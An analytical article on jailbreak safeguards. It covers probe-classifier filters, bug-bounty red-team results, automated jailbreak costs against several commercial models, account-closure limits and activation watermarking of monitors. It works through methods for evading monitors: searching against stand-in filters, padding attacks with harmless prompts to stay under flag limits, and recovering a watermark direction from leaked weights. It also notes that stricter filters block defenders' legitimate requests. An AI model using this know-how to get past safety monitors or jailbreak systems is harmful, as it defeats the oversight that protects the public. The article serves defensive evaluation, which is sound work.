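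Combining the scores also makes the system more accurate. On attacks collected from human testers, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the second classifier's than another language-model classifier's did, so the probe and the second classifier were less likely to miss the same attacks. The best combination of the two did much better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, though equal weights did nearly as well.

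### One vulnerability in 198,000 queries

Anthropic had human testers attack four versions of the system. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

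The intervals in the table treat the number of vulnerabilities as a Poisson variable, which is the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. For the single vulnerability in the last row, the upper limit is the expected count λ at which one or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025

This gives an upper limit of λ = 5.57. The lower limit is λ = 0.025, the value at which one or more would turn up 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 198,000 queries gives the interval for the rate.

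| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.050% |

The last system has the lowest rate, but its interval overlaps widely with the first system's. Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference, so a direct comparison is better. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in the first system and one in the last, which received 22% of the two systems' combined queries. If both were equally vulnerable, one or none of the 14 would be in the last system about 15% of the time. The results favour the last system but don't rule out luck. They would have been much more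 convincing if testers had also sent it 695,000 queries and found vulnerabilities at the same rate. That would have produced three or four vulnerabilities against the first system's 13, and so few would occur by chance only 1% to 2.5% of the time.

Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because they assume that every query is an independent chance of success. One skilled tester can find several related vulnerabilities, and testers may use thousands of queries to refine one idea.

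The tests also differed in ways that affect the rate. For the two-stage systems, Anthropic stopped charging testers' queries against a limited credit. Free queries encourage people to send more of them, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the filter is no better. Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for very detailed answers and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Testers therefore had less reason to report an attack that answered six questions, even though that was enough to count as a vulnerability. But they now received sample questions and marking schemes, which probably helped them. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, and the systems protected different Claude models.

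The query counts exclude anyone who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused. This removes people who used the free access for ordinary work, but it would also remove an attacker who prepared carefully and rarely triggered the filter.

No tester found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the last system. Testers had found four on the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, with a 32% chance of producing none. Testers in the same bounty programme also found no such jailbreak on the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme had evidently not attracted the strongest attackers, or had not given them enough reason to persist.

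In an earlier test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the first generation for a reward of up to $15,000. In over 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the normal detail. The prototype was harder to beat than later versions because it refused far more harmless requests. When testers later attacked a version fit for everyday use, they found the four universal jailbreaks. The prototype test also showed that a bug elsewhere in the system can undo the work of a good filter. One report at first looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

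The tester who found the last system's one vulnerability took 30 hours, but all testers together spent an estimated 1,736. Attackers can't know in advance whether they will be the one who succeeds, so the total is a better guide to the expected cost, which is about $87,000 at $50 an hour. But because there was only one success, the interval around the hours per vulnerability is wide, from about 310 to nearly 69,000.

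### From $58 upwards

Automated attacks can be far cheaper than human ones. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested complete commercial systems for the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They assembled jailbreaks from 67 known components and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

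| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by experts | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as absolute costs. Experts' choices worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% for random choices, and 46% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.8%. An attacker's skill can therefore affect the price more than which of these two models they attack.

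The other two models may still have universal jailbreaks despite the zeros. With none found in 1,000 random combinations, the true share could still be nearly 0.4% of the more than 100 million combinations the components can form. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that use the target's responses to search for a working prompt. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

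The counts for the weaker models may be too low. The program that judged the answers missed 24% of those that human reviewers considered successful and counted 2% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to reach a measured rate of 75%. Hundreds did reach it, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of answer, but some real universal jailbreaks probably measured below 75%.

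*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated attack took 660,000 queries and $330 against one deployed classifier, and 800,000 queries and $210 against another. The accounts used were reportedly exempt from bans. At a twentieth of a cent or less per query, the price deters almost nobody, so the attacker's main problem is the number of queries.

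The effort of finding a jailbreak also differs from the effort of using one that someone else has published. Anthropic accounted for this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it published in 2026 with details of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The scale's four criteria are how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score on the last criterion, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps secret, can score zero.

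Developers can also make attacks harder by blocking more requests. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so a cybersecurity request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic says the filter blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests from people who mostly defend networks. Measuring only the attacker's effort leaves out the work these users lose when the filter is made stricter.

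### When every failure counts against the account

A filter that judges each prompt separately does not take earlier failed attempts into account. An operator who keeps a record of flagged prompts can use it to help detect attacks, because an attacker searching for a bypass usually produces many more flagged prompts than an ordinary user.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) pointed out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that queries shouldn't all be counted equally, because a flagged query can get an account slowed down or suspended and so costs the attacker more. They found that existing attacks triggered many flags, and designed new ones that triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, though some needed many more queries in total. Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent, a new account costs $10, and the operator closes an account after ten flags. Each flag then costs the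 attacker $1. An attack with 100,000 queries, half of them flagged, costs $100 in queries and $50,000 in accounts. An attack with twice as many queries but 7.3 times fewer flags would cost about $7,000 in total.

If the operator closes an account after B failures, the attacker has at most B attempts to get a first success. With independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of success is again

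1 − (1 − p)^B

With p = 0.01 and B = 10, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%. An attacker allowed only five failures would have a 4.9% chance.

With account closure, the attacker still needs 100 attempts on average, but has to spread them over 1/0.096, or about 10.5, accounts. At $10 per account, that costs $105. The policy works well if opening an account requires an identity check or a long payment history, and badly if accounts are free. It also depends on recognising that several accounts belong to one person, which is difficult if their prompts have little in common. The Gemini experiments showed that unrelated first drafts can work as well as repeated revisions.

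The formula's independence assumption is doubtful because attackers can learn from failures, as GPT-5 did against the high-stakes probe. If p starts at 0.01 and doubles after every two failures, the chance of success within ten attempts is about 48%, not 9.6%. The formula can also overestimate success. If one attacker in ten has a method with p = 0.1 and the others have methods that never work, however many accounts they open, the average p is still 0.01, but only 6.5% of all attackers succeed within ten attempts.

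A second assumption is that the operator notices every failure. Many attempts fail without a flag, for example because the model misunderstands a disguised request and gives a harmless answer. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and f the chance that the filter flags it. Attempts that do neither cost the attacker only a query, so what matters is which of the other two events comes first. The chance of succeeding before the Bth flag is

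1 − (f / (s + f))^B

With s = 0.01 and f = 0.99, the chance is again 9.6%. If the attacker could reduce the flags by a factor of 7.3 without succeeding less often, f would be 0.136 and the chance would rise to 51%. An attacker therefore gains as much from failing without being flagged as from succeeding more often, so a developer who tests account limits has to measure both the flag rate and the success rate.

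Operators can't make B very small, because harmless prompts also trigger flags. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 10,000 harmless prompts over a few years can expect five flags. A rule that closed accounts after a total of five flags would shut out 56% of such users. Counting only recent flags works much better. If flags fell at random, the chance of five or more in a given batch of 100 harmless prompts would be about one in 400 million. An attacker who had half of their attempts flagged would reach five flags after about ten attempts.

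Honest users whose work resembles the harmful subject are the most likely to lose their accounts by mistake. A toxicologist may ask about poisons every day, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. The operator therefore needs to have a person review the account or offer verified access. An attacker can also stay under a limit on recent flags by sending harmless prompts in between. If half of 660,000 attack queries triggered flags, keeping to four flags per 100 prompts would require more than eight million prompts. At a twentieth of a cent each, they would cost about $4,100, but that many prompts from one account would be conspicuous.

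Monitoring can also catch an attack that has already succeeded. In a 2026 statement about access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that probably no provider can currently prevent all jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to monitor for successful ones so it could stop them quickly. Like retraining a filter after someone notices a jailbreak, monitoring works better against long projects than against single questions.

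An attacker who searches for a bypass on a copy of the filter and then sends only the prompts that work leaves no failed attempts for account monitoring to count.

### Keeping the direction secret

Activation watermarking, which Aremu and colleagues first published in March 2026, is meant to make such a copy useless. An ordinary probe relies on a direction the model already has, so anyone who trains a probe on the same model will find a similar one. Aremu and colleagues instead choose a direction at random and train the model to use it.

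A secret key determines a random vector w for one of the model's layers. The developer then fine-tunes the model on harmful and harmless answers. At each token t the loss is

KL_t − λ · r_t · c_t for a harmful answer

KL_t + λ · r_t · c_t for a harmless one

where c_t is the cosine similarity between the token's activation and w. Minimising the loss turns activations towards w in harmful answers and away from it in harmless ones. KL_t measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of the original, λ sets the strength of the watermark, and r_t rises from 0 to 1 so that later tokens count more. When the model is in use, the monitor averages c_t over the answer, again favouring later tokens, and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

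Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so an attacker who knows the method and trains a copy with a different key learns almost nothing about w. Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using a genetic algorithm to search for prompts. They ran one version of the search without considering the monitor, and another that also rewarded prompts for evading a stand-in for it. The stand-in was another probe, a watermark with the wrong key or, for both guard models, a smaller guard model. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate.

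| Monitor | Search ignored the monitor | Search used a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

A stand-in helped the attacker against the ordinary probe but not against the watermark, although both had the same training data and layer. Across pairs of different keys, the watermark's miss rate ranged from 24% to 59%.

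An attacker can choose the better method, which against the watermark was to ignore it. That got 68% of harmful answers through. Aremu and colleagues emphasise the 37% that got through when the attack tried to evade the watermark, which is less than half of the next-best result in that column. If we compare the worst result for the defender in each row, the watermark let through 68% and the others 88% to 93%, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one. Aremu and colleagues explain the drop from 68% to 37% by noting that evading one key doesn't carry over to another. That explains why the attack gains nothing, but not why it does worse than ignoring the watermark.

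In another test, the attacker required each prompt to evade four different keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates did, and six of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded a fifth key. That rate is about the same as with one key, so the extra keys don't seem to have helped the attacker. With only 16 candidates, however, the confidence interval runs from 18% to 61%.

The watermark makes the model slightly worse at programming and school mathematics, where benchmark scores fell by 2.2 and 1.7 points, and hardly changes its scores on general reasoning. Fine-tuning took about four hours on one graphics processor, so replacing a compromised key takes little computation for a model of this size. It would take far more for a leading commercial model, and the developer would have to test the new version again before release.

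The direction also stays secret only while the fine-tuned weights are private. Anyone who had the weights could recover it by taking a difference between means, because the training pushes harmful and harmless answers apart along that direction. The method therefore suits a company that runs a fine-tuned open model on its own servers, but not one that publishes the fine-tuned weights.

The watermark's results also depend on the monitor working silently, so an operator who used the monitor to block answers couldn't rely on those results. The operator could instead record flags and close the account later. The attacker would then learn only that some earlier answers had triggered the monitor, but would already have those answers, so this approach suits requests where one answer does little damage.
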